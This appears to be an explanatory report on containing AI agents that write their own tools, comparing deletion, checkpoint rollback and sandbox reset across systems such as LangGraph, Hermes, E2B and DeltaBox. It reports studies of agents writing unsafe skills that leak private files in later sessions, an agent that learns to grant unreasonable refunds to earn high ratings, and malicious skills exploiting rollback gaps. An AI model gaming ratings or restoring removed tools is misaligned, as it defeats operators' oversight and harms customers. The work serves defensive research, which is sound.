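# Rollback and deletion as containment for AI agents that write their own tools

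## What are agents that write their own tools, and what counts as undoing a capability?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads the state of its surroundings, picks an action such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the run. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the software around the model the harness, and include in it the prompts, tool definitions, memory stores, skill libraries and orchestration code. A tool is a piece of code or an interface that the agent can call to act. For a long time human engineers supplied the tools, but some agents now write their own. When no tool in the harness fits the task, the agent writes one, saves it, and reuses it in later work.

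The model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) usually stay the same while the agent adds files. An operator can delete a file, restore an earlier copy of the software, or discard the sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine in which the agent's code runs. These steps may not remove the agent's new capability, depending on where the tool has left traces and what one means by removing it.

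### The tool-writing loop

The design goes back to Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). Voyager ran on GPT-4, which its makers could query but not retrain, so the agent had to store everything it learned outside the model.

Each cycle starts with GPT-4 proposing a task based on the agent's inventory, position and record of earlier successes and failures. GPT-4 then writes a short program for the task, such as crafting a stone shovel. The prompt specifies a generic function because more complex functions will reuse it later. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 revises it using messages from the game (e.g. the agent needs two more planks) and from the code interpreter (e.g. no such item exists). A second GPT-4 instance, the critic, judges from the agent's state whether the task is complete and, if not, suggests what to change. If the agent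 is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.

When the critic approves a program, the agent saves it to its skill library, which stores tools and procedures for later use. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and the system files the program under an embedding of that description, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For a new task, the agent drafts a rough plan, combines it with feedback from the game, and fetches the five skills whose descriptions are the closest match. Those skills go into GPT-4's prompt so the next program it writes can call them. Simple programs become parts of complex ones, which are also saved to the library.

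The skill library is separate from the world in which the agent acts, so resetting the world does not remove the agent's skills. When Wang and colleagues tested the agent on unfamiliar tasks, they emptied its inventory and started a new Minecraft world, but let it keep its skills. Deleting one program may also leave the capability in place, because the agent finds skills by similarity of meaning. The next search still returns five programs, including any near-duplicate of the deleted one.

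Later systems vary in when they write a tool and how long they keep it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Voyager's open-ended exploration with agents such as Alita and Live-SWE-agent, which often build a tool when they find a gap in what they can do. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent, mostly reuses its tools within the same software issue, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). Other agents keep their tools permanently. Tool writing is now common. In *CUAWright* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one code file in 89 tasks (84.8%) of OSWorld 2, a test of computer use. It created 776 such files and ran 192 of them, about a quarter, more than once.

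The reason to keep a tool is that reusing it saves computation. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an industrial alarm-handling agent that used to write new database queries for each step of a written procedure, over 10 to 20 model turns. Its replacement calls a ready-made tool once per step. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a demonstration in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote lookup and summary tools for a set of similar spreadsheets. The first task took 15.7% more tokens than it would have without the tools, but after five tasks the agent had saved about 110,000 tokens overall. This was a single demonstration, and Wei and colleagues note that its two sets of cost figures do not quite agree. Still, one would expect an agent to use extra tokens to build a tool and recover them only by keeping it,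 which gives operators a continuing reason not to delete the tool library.

Agents often keep skills, which are stored procedures they load when a task calls for them. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish skills from tools. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, while a skill also has a condition for when it applies, a sequence of steps and a rule for when to stop, and it may call several tools. Commercial products have adopted the format. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent discovers and loads as needed, and the company published the format as an open standard in December 2025 so that skills could move between platforms. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* is a deployed agent that creates skills from its own experience and improves them during use. It stores them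 in one main folder, and according to Nous Research's *Skills System* the agent can modify or delete any skill there. If an operator removes a skill from that folder, the agent might put it back, because it has much the same access to the folder as the operator.

By 2026 some agents were also rewriting their own harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the editable parts into four: context and memory management, control of the agent's loop, the interface through which it acts, and the checks it runs before it stops. They describe a common cycle in which the system diagnoses recurring failures from past runs, proposes a code change, validates it on test tasks and deploys it. In *Self-Harness* (2026) the model that does the work also proposes the changes. Only changes that pass regression tests enter the live harness, and the system logs the rejected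 ones. Other systems in Shah and Kathrotia's review keep an archive of harness variants that later rounds of search can branch from. Such an agent can change both its tools and the code that loads them, and it may still have access to versions no longer in use.

### A bulk-email tool and where it leaves traces

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can read orders, send one email at a time and run code in a sandbox. A delivery problem delays four hundred orders, and an employee asks the agent to let the customers know. The agent writes a program that takes a list of orders and a template and sends one message per customer. It tries the program on two test addresses, fixes an error, and saves it under the description "notify many customers at once". A week later it uses the tool again to announce a price change. Then it writes a second tool, for late-payment reminders,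 which calls the first. Later, the operator discovers that the agent has been emailing people who had opted out, and wants the whole thing undone.

By then the tool is in many places.

| Place | What the bulk-email tool may leave there |
|---|---|
| Skill library | The program, its description and the index entry that leads the agent to it |
| Later skills | The reminder skill, which calls the mailer or contains a copy of its code |
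| Logs | The program's full text, the test runs and the drafts that failed |
| Memory summaries | A line such as "for delays, mail all affected customers in one batch" |
| Live context | The code and description in the conversation now under way |
| Running processes | A scheduled job that sends reminders every morning |
| Caches and indexes | A saved list of customer addresses |
| Credentials | A key for the mail service, still valid |
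| Outside services | Messages in customers' inboxes, a template stored with the mail provider |
| Model weights | A readiness to write such programs, if someone later trains the model on the logs |

Published systems have counterparts to most of these rows. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) defines a tool as a named program that the agent retains across tasks, and adds that a tool may depend on indexes or cached metadata that outlive any one task. Wei and colleagues conclude that recovery has to cover "derived skills, memory, and caches as well as tracked code". The agent derived both the reminder skill and the line in the memory summary from the mailer, but they are separate artifacts, and a search of the library for the mailer's filename may find neither.

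The last row applies only to agents that alter their own model, which most of these agents never do. When they do, the effects are hard to remove. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they had created, and found that they behaved less safely afterwards. An extra round of safety training raised one such model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained itself.

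### Why an operator would want a tool gone

The most mundane reason to remove a tool is that it doesn't work well. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which human-curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

Security is a more pressing concern. Shao and colleagues built 25 test cases, each around a different type of software vulnerability, and gave the agent two similar tasks in each. The first was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a chance to write and save a tool. The second was a similar request where carelessness could do damage, such as unpacking an archive that someone might have tampered with. A language model then judged whether the agent had handled the second task unsafely. Across eight models, the average rate of unsafe handling was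 65.5%, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%" for leading models in general, but only GPT-4o reaches that level in the detailed results.) With 25 cases per model, one case moves a model's score by four points, so the ranking means little, though the overall rate is harder to dismiss.

Those failures were of two kinds. On average, the saved tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, typically by leaving out a check. Deleting the tool would deal with the first kind, provided the agent did not write it the same way again, but would do little for the second. A tool can also be adequate in one setting and harmful in another. In one of the hand-made examples, an agent wrote a program to find personal details in customer data, then reused it on medical records, where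 it left in ages and postal codes that someone could use to re-identify patients.

The problem can also be in an agent's memory rather than in a tool. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent over 100 rounds of conversation, with a memory of past cases and their ratings. Its answers to a fixed set of test queries stayed about as safe as before until round 60, then abruptly became less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. Since there was no program to delete, an operator would have had to find and delete the memory entries.

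Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, isolated the effect of saved skills. Every task began in a new container with a new conversation. When the task ended, the system discarded its files, processes and chat history and kept only the skill library. The experiment ran 25 episodes of 21 tasks, 525 in all. In each episode, blocks of malicious tasks alternated with blocks of related harmless ones, and the agent's skill-writing method updated the library after every block. Each episode ended with three harmless tasks in a fresh session. Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with up to six skill-writing methods each, for a total of 21 combinations.

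All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In 19, the agent retrieved one in the fresh session, and in 15 it then did harm, although nobody had asked for anything harmful in that session. In the paper's example, a user has the agent set up a code-repository hook that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and saves it as the team's standard. Much later, a request for the ordinary hooks reproduces the leak. Without the saved skill, the same request is safe. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the fresh session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In two combinations they studied more closely, a single block of three malicious tasks brought the rate to 35.3%, and two more blocks raised it only to 41.3%.

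An attacker wrote nine of the 21 tasks in each episode, a larger share than most deployments would see, and all four agents ran on the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7. Language models judged the runs, though an independent judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 93.6% of the runs the annotators checked. These limitations do not change the main result, which is that discarding the container and the conversation after every task did not stop the harm from returning.

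The experiment also measured how much useful work is lost when skills are removed. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent completed more of its legitimate work in the fresh session than an agent whose library never changed, because the unsafe step was embedded in an otherwise useful skill. Mao and colleagues built a safeguard that checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them, and retires skills as evidence of harm accumulates. On OpenClaw, it cut harm in the fresh session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completed work fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With the retirement step switched off, harm was 5.3% and completed work 60.7%. Retirement therefore prevented two harmful outcomes in 150 runs but left thirty fewer tasks completed. A variant that tests each repair against harmless tasks before accepting it, and puts doubtful skills in reversible quarantine first, recovered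 most of the lost work at 5.3% harm.

### Three operations and three senses of undoing

An operator has three basic operations available. Deletion removes the tool's file or its entry in the library. A reset discards the sandbox and starts a new one from its base image, the standard template for every sandbox. Rollback returns chosen parts of the system to a checkpoint, a record of their earlier state. Checkpoints vary widely in what they include. The recovery boundary separates the state a checkpoint restores from the state it leaves alone. External effects, such as messages that have already reached customers, lie outside this boundary.

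Undoing a capability can succeed in three senses, from weakest to strongest. Artifact removal means the tool's file or record is gone, which one can check by looking. Behavioural removal means the agent acts as if it had never had the tool. One can check this by comparison, as in Mao and colleagues' experiment, which ran the same tasks with an agent whose library had stayed as it was at the start. Capability removal means the agent can no longer do what the tool let it do, even by building the tool again.

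The bulk-email tool shows how much these can differ. If the operator deletes the mailer from the library, that is artifact removal, and it may be nothing more. If the reminder skill contains its own copy of the code, it will keep sending emails. If it calls the deleted program instead, it will fail with an error, which is exactly the kind of feedback that prompts an agent like Voyager to write new code. The memory summary still contains the recommendation to email everyone in one batch.

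A reset can achieve even less if the library is stored outside the sandbox, as it was in Mao and colleagues' experiment, because the new sandbox receives the same skills as the old one, including the mailer. The reset does stop any reminder job running inside the old sandbox, which deletion would have missed.

Rollback works better if the checkpoint is early enough and covers enough. Suppose it dates from the morning before the delivery problem and covers the library, the memory and the conversation. Restoring it removes the mailer and everything the agent derived from it in those stores, and for a while the agent behaves as it did before. But the agent still has the same model, the function for sending a single email, and the sandbox where it can write a loop around that function. When the next delivery problem comes, it is in the same position as when it first wrote the mailer. Some systems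 are designed to fall back on writing code. The industrial alarm-handling agent does so whenever a ready-made tool is missing or fails.

Achieving the strongest of the three senses does not guarantee the other two. The operator could leave every file in place and withdraw the agent's permission to send email by any route. This would remove the capability, at least for email, without removing any artifact. The mailer would still be in the library, and the agent would keep finding it, calling it and failing. None of the three operations withdraws this permission, because it depends on credentials and the mail provider's settings, which deletion, reset and most rollbacks leave unchanged. Wei and colleagues recommend separating capability from authority from the start, so that an agent that creates a new capability does not automatically gain the authority to use it.

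Which sense an operator needs depends on what was wrong. If the mailer only had a bug that showed customers each other's addresses, removing the code and its copies is enough, and a correct rewrite by the agent would be welcome. If the agent has picked up the habit of mailing people who opted out, the shop has to remove that habit wherever it is stored. The shop needs capability removal only if it has decided that the agent must never send bulk email, and deleting the tool's file is then only a small part of the work.

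## What does a checkpoint restore?

Rollback can remove a tool only from the places the checkpoint covers. Those places vary widely among current systems, although nearly all of them use the word "checkpoint". Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve agent systems in *Safe to Resume?* and found three kinds of recovery boundary. Some systems restore framework state, which is the harness's record of the conversation and of progress on the task. Others restore the workspace, which is the set of project files the agent edits. A few restore a whole machine, including its disk, memory and running programs.

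### Framework state

LangGraph, a library from the company LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. The library runs the graph in steps, executing whichever nodes are due at each step. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, it saves a snapshot at the end of each step. The snapshot contains the values the nodes have built up so far (messages and intermediate results), the nodes due next, and some bookkeeping. A graph with two nodes in a row produces four snapshots: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node.

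A developer rolls back a LangGraph agent by restarting its graph from an earlier snapshot. LangGraph keeps the results of the nodes before that point and runs the later nodes again, including their model calls and requests to outside services. The number of snapshots depends on a setting. In the fastest mode, LangGraph writes to storage only when a run ends, so there are no intermediate snapshots to return to.

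The snapshot leaves out any files that a node wrote and any programs it started. It probably leaves out the agent's saved tools too. A snapshot belongs to a single thread, roughly one conversation, and LangChain provides a separate "store" outside the graph's state for information that should outlast a thread, such as user preferences and shared knowledge. A skill library is this sort of information, and restoring a thread does not change the store.

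CrewAI, a framework for coordinating several agents with different roles, sets a similar limit on what a checkpoint covers but saves more within it. Wu and colleagues list the saved contents as task progress, outputs, and the agents' memory and runtime attributes. CrewAI writes a checkpoint whenever a chosen event occurs, by default the completion of a task. A developer can choose a more frequent event, such as every completed model call, but this produces many more files. A restored run does not repeat tasks that the checkpoint records as finished. If one of those tasks produced a file that someone has since deleted, the run will not recreate it, because the checkpoint still lists the task as done.

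### Workspace files

Coding agents work mostly in files, and their checkpoints usually rely on Git, the standard version-control program. The agent's harness saves copies of the project in a "shadow" Git repository, separate from the project's own, so the copies don't clutter the project's history. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a code editor, does this by default after file changes and terminal commands. It ties each copy to a point in the task's history, and the user can restore the files, the task history, or both.

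Hermes, the skill-writing agent introduced earlier, has a similar feature, but it is off by default because most users never roll back and the copies take up space, according to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*. With the feature on, Hermes saves the project just before the agent writes a file or runs a command listed as destructive, at most once per directory in each turn of the conversation. It skips files larger than 10 MB, directories with more than 50,000 files, the user's home directory, and the contents of any Git repository nested inside the project. A rollback restores the files and usually removes the most recent turn of the conversation, but no earlier turns.

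Rollback in Hermes suits an agent that edits files directly better than one that writes programs to edit them. An ordinary rollback keeps the user's own edits, which it identifies by comparing each file with a record of what the agent last wrote there. That record covers only changes made with the agent's file-writing tools. If the agent wrote and ran a program that changed a file, the file would no longer match the record, and the rollback would presumably treat the change as the user's and keep it. A separate option overwrites everything. When the agent's commands run in a container, Hermes takes no checkpoints of the files there and will not roll them back, so an operator who isolates the agent this way loses this kind of rollback.

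Checkpoints normally don't cover the skill library either. By default, Hermes saves new skills in a folder in its own directory rather than in the project. That folder has a separate recovery system, which Nous Research's *Curator* describes. Hermes takes a snapshot of the folder before an optional background pass that merges overlapping skills. It also keeps a ledger of every change to a skill, recording whether the user, the agent or the background process made it and what the files contained before and after. An operator can reverse a single entry. Reversing a skill's creation removes the files it added without changing the rest of the library, and reversing a deletion restores the skill.

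So one product has two sets of checkpoints, which normally don't overlap in what they cover. Restoring from either set first saves the current state, so that the user can undo a mistaken rollback. This means that if the user rolls back to get rid of a tool, a copy of it remains on the disk even when the rollback succeeds.

Because files and conversation can stop matching in this way, some researchers have tried to keep them together. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records both as a pair before each decision the model makes. An agent that judges itself to be stuck can return to an earlier pair of its choice. The system then reverts modified files, restores deleted ones and removes new ones, and it takes the earlier model outputs and tool results from a log instead of running those steps again. It covers only the workspace's directory tree and cannot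 undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to running programs.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They also tested versions with one part removed.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation goes back, files stay as they are | 43.9% |
| Files go back, conversation stays as it is | 65.9% |
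| Both go back, with no notes from the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Rolling back the conversation but not the files did worse than never rolling back. The agent resumed with an outdated description of its environment, and changes from the abandoned attempt were still in its way. Each of the 82 tasks is worth 1.2 percentage points, so the gap between 62.2% and 65.9% means little, but a drop of 18 points is harder to attribute to chance.

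The notes in the fourth row summarize the abandoned attempt. AgentRewind adds them to the restored conversation so that the agent does not repeat its mistakes, and they help a great deal with finishing tasks. But they are a problem for an operator who wants to remove a capability, because the agent can learn from them what it built last time and how well it worked. Containment would require withholding some of the information that a recovery system deliberately preserves.

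### The whole machine

The widest of the three boundaries covers everything inside the sandbox. E2B, a company that provides isolated cloud sandboxes for agents, lets an application save a snapshot of a running sandbox at any moment. The service briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its file system and memory, including running processes and loaded data, and then resumes it. E2B does not take snapshots on a schedule, so the developer has to decide when to take them. Restoring a snapshot starts a new sandbox, and one snapshot can start many. The snapshot leaves out anything the harness stores elsewhere, which may include the conversation and the skill library.

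Saving a whole machine takes time. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, ran E2B's software on their own servers and measured an average of 1,072 milliseconds to take a checkpoint and 425 to restore one. CubeSandbox, a similar system, took 840 and 644. An operator who rolls back once after an incident would hardly notice the delay, but some agents search for a solution by trying a step, judging the result, going back and trying another, and they may do this dozens of times in one task. On such a workload, checkpoints and restores took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. Speed also matters for containment, because if checkpoints are fast enough to take after every action, there is more likely to be one from just before the agent wrote the unwanted tool.

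DeltaBox is much faster because it saves only what has changed. Dong and colleagues found that one step of a search changes, on average, about 0.005% of a sandbox's file data and 12.2% of its process memory, so copying everything each time is mostly wasted work.

DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers, and only the top layer is writable. When a program reads a file, the system uses the copy nearest the top. When a program changes a file in a lower layer, the system copies the file into the top layer and changes the copy, leaving the older version intact (copy-on-write). To take a checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. To roll back, it switches to the checkpoint's list of layers and adds a new empty layer on top. No files move, so the switch takes the same time however far back the checkpoint is.

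Linux already had a layered file system of this kind, but its layers were fixed at mount time, and changing them meant closing every open file. Dong and colleagues modified it so that the layers can change while the agent is running. They also use a disk format that shares unmodified blocks between versions of a file, so a small edit to a large file uses new space only for the 4-kilobyte blocks it changes.

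DeltaBox checkpoints memory on the same principle. The Linux operation fork duplicates a running process. The duplicate shares the original's memory, and the system copies a page (a small block of memory) only when one of the two processes writes to it. At each checkpoint the agent's process forks, and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate as a template. To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current process and forks the template, and the new process continues from the instruction after the checkpoint.

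Templates use memory, so the system can discard old ones. It also writes each checkpoint to disk in the background with CRIU, a Linux program for saving and restoring processes. It restores from the disk copy when the template is gone, or when the agent had several threads or child processes running, which a fork would not duplicate correctly.

DeltaBox takes 10.83 milliseconds on average to make a checkpoint, and it does this while the agent waits for the model's reply, so the agent loses no time. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds from a template and 9.29 milliseconds from the disk copy. Across whole searches, managing checkpoints took 1–2% of the total time.

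Files and memory have to be restored together for the same reason that files and conversation do in AgentRewind. A running process holds open files, loaded code and the results of earlier reads. If only the files are restored, the process still has contents in memory that are no longer on the disk, while restoring only the process leaves it working with files that have changed in ways it has no record of. DeltaBox therefore captures both halves of a checkpoint between agent actions. A checkpoint becomes available only when both halves are registered, and after a restore the agent receives no commands until both are back in place. Likewise, deleting a saved tool's file doesn't remove the tool's code from the memory of a process that has already loaded it.

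Even this checkpoint covers only part of the machine. DeltaBox runs several branches of a search inside one virtual machine. The branches share the operating-system kernel, a helper process that handles connections to the model, and all files outside the task's repository, none of which a checkpoint covers. DeltaBox captures running processes, as E2B does, but covers fewer files. After a rollback, the frozen layers of later checkpoints, including any tools in them, remain until the system reclaims the space.

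Replit is an online platform where an agent builds applications. Its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a checkpoint as a complete snapshot of files, installed packages, conversation, agent memory and database contents. But a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and it never automatically restores the production database (the one an application's real users depend on). An operator therefore has to check both what the checkpoint contains and what a rollback restores by default.

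In other systems the operator chooses what a checkpoint saves. Hawk, the evaluation organisation METR's system for running agents, saves no sandbox folders by default, so each task has to declare which ones to include. This makes it explicit what is saved, but an agent that writes its own tools may save one in a folder that the task's author did not think to list.

### Old state joined to present state

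The same thing happens at all three boundaries, and Wu and colleagues describe it with a simple model. They treat an agent system as a set of processes P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, using the term broadly enough to include the conversation, a sub-agent, a tool's runtime and the workspace's file system. Each process moves through its own sequence of states. A checkpoint records the states of some processes, and those processes form its recovery boundary, K. Everything beyond the agent system, such as mailboxes, payment services and remote databases, is the outside world, W.

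Suppose an operator rolls back at time t. The system resumes from this combination:

X = ( sᵢ for each Pᵢ in K,  ρⱼ for each Pⱼ not in K,  W at time t )

Here sᵢ is the state that the checkpoint recorded for a component, and ρⱼ is the state of a component that the checkpoint doesn't cover. An uncovered component may still be in its present state, may have crashed and restarted from an even earlier one, or may have been rebuilt from another source. The outside world W stays as it is now, because a checkpoint restores nothing there even if it covers every component (K = P).

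Even if a checkpoint is accurate and the restore works as designed, the agent may end up in a situation that no uninterrupted run could have produced. Wu and colleagues call the property lost in such cases "execution continuity". It requires the approvals, test results and records that an agent relies on to fit together as parts of one possible history.

Their five types of failure are different ways of losing it. The customer-service agent from the previous section can illustrate each.

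- Missing internal state: the checkpoint omits something inside the system that the resumed run needs. The conversation goes back to a point where the agent had just tested the mailer, but the mailer's file is outside the checkpoint and has changed since.
- Inconsistent internal state: the rollback brings back both pieces, but from different moments. The conversation includes the successful test, while the restored file is the version from before the agent fixed the error.
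- Outdated view of the outside world: the restored state depends on outside facts that have changed. The agent has a list of customers who accept email, and some of them have opted out since the checkpoint.
- Divergent replay: the agent repeats the steps after the checkpoint and gets a different result, because language models and outside services do not always give the same answer twice. An approval or test result from the original run may then apply to something it was never meant for.
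- Unrecorded external effect: the agent did something in the outside world after the checkpoint, and the rollback erases its record of having done so. The four hundred customers have their messages, but the agent's records show them as unsent.

### How common these failures are

To find out how often this happens, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), for a total of 1,735 executions. Terminal-Bench, which covers programming, system configuration and similar command-line work, supplied 241 of the tasks. The other 106 came from AgentBench and involved shell commands, databases and a simulated household. Every run used DeepSeek-v4 as the model.

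In each execution, the agent completed the task while the researchers' software recorded what it did and which checkpoints the system created. Language-model agents then worked out which later steps depended on which earlier states and flagged possible failures. Next, the software restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery mechanism and, where necessary, reran the later steps. A failure counted only if it appeared after the rollback. For divergent replay, the software repeated the later steps three times. Wu and colleagues inspected all the executions by hand and calculated that 98.7% of the reported failures were real and that the software had missed almost none.

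The table gives the share of executions in which each failure occurred at least once. The figures for individual systems are derived from the published counts.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 86.5% | 94.5% | 73.2% | 81.8% | 0% | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent internal state | 0% | 0% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 0% | 28.2% |
| Outdated view of the outside world | 28.5% | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
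| Divergent replay | 65.7% | 79.5% | 63.4% | 79.3% | 50.4% | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effect | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

The overall rates depend heavily on which systems were in the study. The 28.2% rate for inconsistent state is an average of about 70% in the two systems that restore workspace files and zero in the other three. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records at a single moment, so those records agree with each other, but they leave out the files the agent was working on. Hermes and Cline include the files and then have to match them to a conversation. Hermes undoes only one turn of the conversation, and Cline lets the user restore the files or the conversation alone. A Cline user who always restores both should avoid some of these mismatches.

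E2B had neither of the internal failures because its snapshot captures the sandbox's disk and memory at the same instant, so nothing inside the sandbox was missing or out of step. This result depends on the set-up, though. E2B has no automatic checkpoints, so the researchers took a snapshot after every completed tool call, which a real developer might not do. Wu and colleagues also point out that a machine snapshot may not cover framework state kept outside the machine. A deployment that stores its conversation or skill library on another server could therefore have the internal failures that E2B avoided.

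These are rates of mismatch, not of security incidents. Whether anyone could exploit a given mismatch depends on the application and on what an attacker can do, but when Wu and colleagues tried to exploit 30 of the confirmed failures with a malicious skill, all 30 attempts succeeded. They defined security-relevant state broadly, as any state whose change could make the task fail or alter its outcome. They also warn against ranking the systems by these figures, because each system creates checkpoints at different times. For example, they attribute CrewAI's zero for outdated outside information to checkpoints made at the start of a task, before the agent has relied on anything outside, although they also describe CrewAI as saving after each completed task.

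Divergent replay was common everywhere, including in half of the E2B runs, so a wider boundary does not make the agent repeat its actions. Wu and colleagues found that runs diverged when the restored state left open what to do next, for example by not specifying the order of steps or the criteria for success. They also found 1,357 phrases in the agents' records whose meaning depended on the moment, such as "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). After a rollback, "now" in a restored note refers to a different time from the one the agent meant.

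The 2.3% figure for unrecorded external effects is the one most likely to mislead, because most of the test tasks involved local files, local databases or simulated environments, and few did anything lasting through an outside service. An agent whose job is to send emails or make payments has far more opportunities for this failure, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for real deployments. In a separate test of 96 workflows that acted on outside services, recovery went wrong in more than 90% of them when a failure occurred after the action but before its record was saved.

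### What each boundary would do to the bulk-email tool

Suppose the online shop's operator has a checkpoint from the morning before the delivery problem, which is early enough to predate the mailer. (Whether systems keep checkpoints that long is another matter.)

A LangGraph-style framework checkpoint returns the conversation to its state that morning. This removes the request to notify customers, the mailer's code and the failed drafts from the conversation. But the saved mailer and the reminder skill that calls it remain in the skill library, and the daily reminder job keeps running. The next time someone asks the agent to contact many customers, it will search its library and find the mailer ready to use, with no record of having written it. CrewAI's checkpoint would also roll back the agents' memory, including the recommendation to email everyone in one batch. Rolling back the conversation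 could make matters worse if an employee had told the agent not to email people who had opted out, because the rollback would remove that correction and keep the tool.

The effect of restoring a workspace checkpoint depends on where the agent saved the mailer. If it is an ordinary program in the project folder, restoring all the files removes it. If it is a Hermes skill, it is normally in a different folder, so the operator has to use the skill ledger or a snapshot of the library. Reversing the ledger entry that created the mailer would leave the reminder skill in place, and if that skill contains its own copy of the code, it will still work. Hermes would remove only the last turn of the conversation, so if the agent wrote the mailer a week earlier in the same conversation, it may still be able to read the code there. Cline could roll back the whole conversation along with the files. Neither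 system would stop the reminder job, because it is a running process.

A machine snapshot restores the most. If the library is inside the sandbox, a new E2B sandbox started from that morning's snapshot has no mailer, no reminder skill and no reminder job. Starting the new sandbox does not remove the old one, though, which may go on sending reminders every morning unless the operator shuts it down. If the harness keeps the library or the conversation on another server, the new sandbox will be clean, but its agent can fetch the mailer straight back. DeltaBox would have the same gap for a library outside the task's repository.

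Rollback doesn't recall the emails or cancel the agent's key for the mail service at any of these boundaries. At the widest boundary, it can also erase opt-outs. If the shop keeps its list of opted-out customers inside the sandbox, the list goes back to that morning's version too, and the agent is again allowed to email everyone who has opted out since then.

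## What survives a sandbox reset?

A rollback returns parts of a system to a chosen moment, so the operator has to know when the trouble began. A reset doesn't require knowing this, because the base image should contain nothing the agent ever wrote. For anything that exists only inside the sandbox, a reset is more thorough than most rollbacks. But an agent that does useful work is usually connected to storage, networks and accounts elsewhere, which a reset leaves unchanged.

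### What goes and what stays

A container usually stores its files in layers, much as DeltaBox does, with a read-only base image at the bottom and a writable layer on top. Discarding the container deletes the writable layer, including everything the agent installed, edited or created there. It also ends the running processes and clears the contents of memory. If the online shop's agent had saved the bulk mailer in the container's own file system and run the daily reminders from there, both would be gone.

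Other things commonly stay, because they exist somewhere else.

| What stays | Why a reset misses it | How it can reach the next run |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted volumes | These are folders on the host machine or on network storage that appear inside the sandbox | The new sandbox mounts the same folders |
| Shared caches | Many sandboxes use one store of downloaded packages and build results, to save time | The next installation or build uses the stored copy |
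| Code repositories | The agent has sent its work to a server | The next run downloads the repository |
| Package registries | Publishing a package puts a copy on a server that others download from | The next run installs the package |
| Logs | Operators send them to another machine | Someone gives the agent its old logs, or trains a model on them |
| Credentials | A key works until whoever issued it withdraws it | The harness passes the same key to the new sandbox |
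| Scheduled jobs | A job set up with a cloud provider runs whether or not the sandbox exists | The job writes to a place that the next run reads |
| Cloud resources | Rented machines and databases belong to an account | The next run uses the same account |
| Anything published or sent | Other people have it | A web search or a reply brings it back |

Operators preserve much of this on purpose. They keep a skill library on a mounted volume so the agent doesn't have to start from nothing each time, and they send logs elsewhere so they can investigate crashes. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the surviving skill library was enough to bring harmful behaviour back.

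A base image can also contain things that a reset should not restore. Many teams regularly rebuild their images from a code repository and a list of packages. If the agent can write to that repository, its changes may end up in the next image, and every new sandbox will start with them. Similarly, if a coding test gives the agent a repository whose history includes the later fix, the answer is part of the starting state, and each reset restores it.

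### Lasting effects and leaks into later runs

Something that outlives a reset can be a problem even if the agent never runs again. For example, a reset can't recall emails the agent sent to four hundred customers, some of whom had asked not to get any. State leakage is a different problem, in which something left over from one run reaches a later run that was meant to start clean. A list of customer addresses on a mounted volume does no harm while nobody reads it, but the next run may find and use it.

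An email that an agent sent before a reset still exists afterward, and it can also influence what the agent does next. If a shop's agent emailed every customer at once and one of them replies, quoting the email in full, the agent may read its own old message in a new sandbox and conclude that the shop normally emails everyone at once.

Leaks and external effects need different kinds of clean-up. Stopping a leak only requires keeping later runs from reading the leftovers, for example by mounting an empty volume or blocking a web address. An external effect lasts until someone changes the affected thing itself, often with help from whoever now holds it, and some effects are irreversible.

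### The confinement problem

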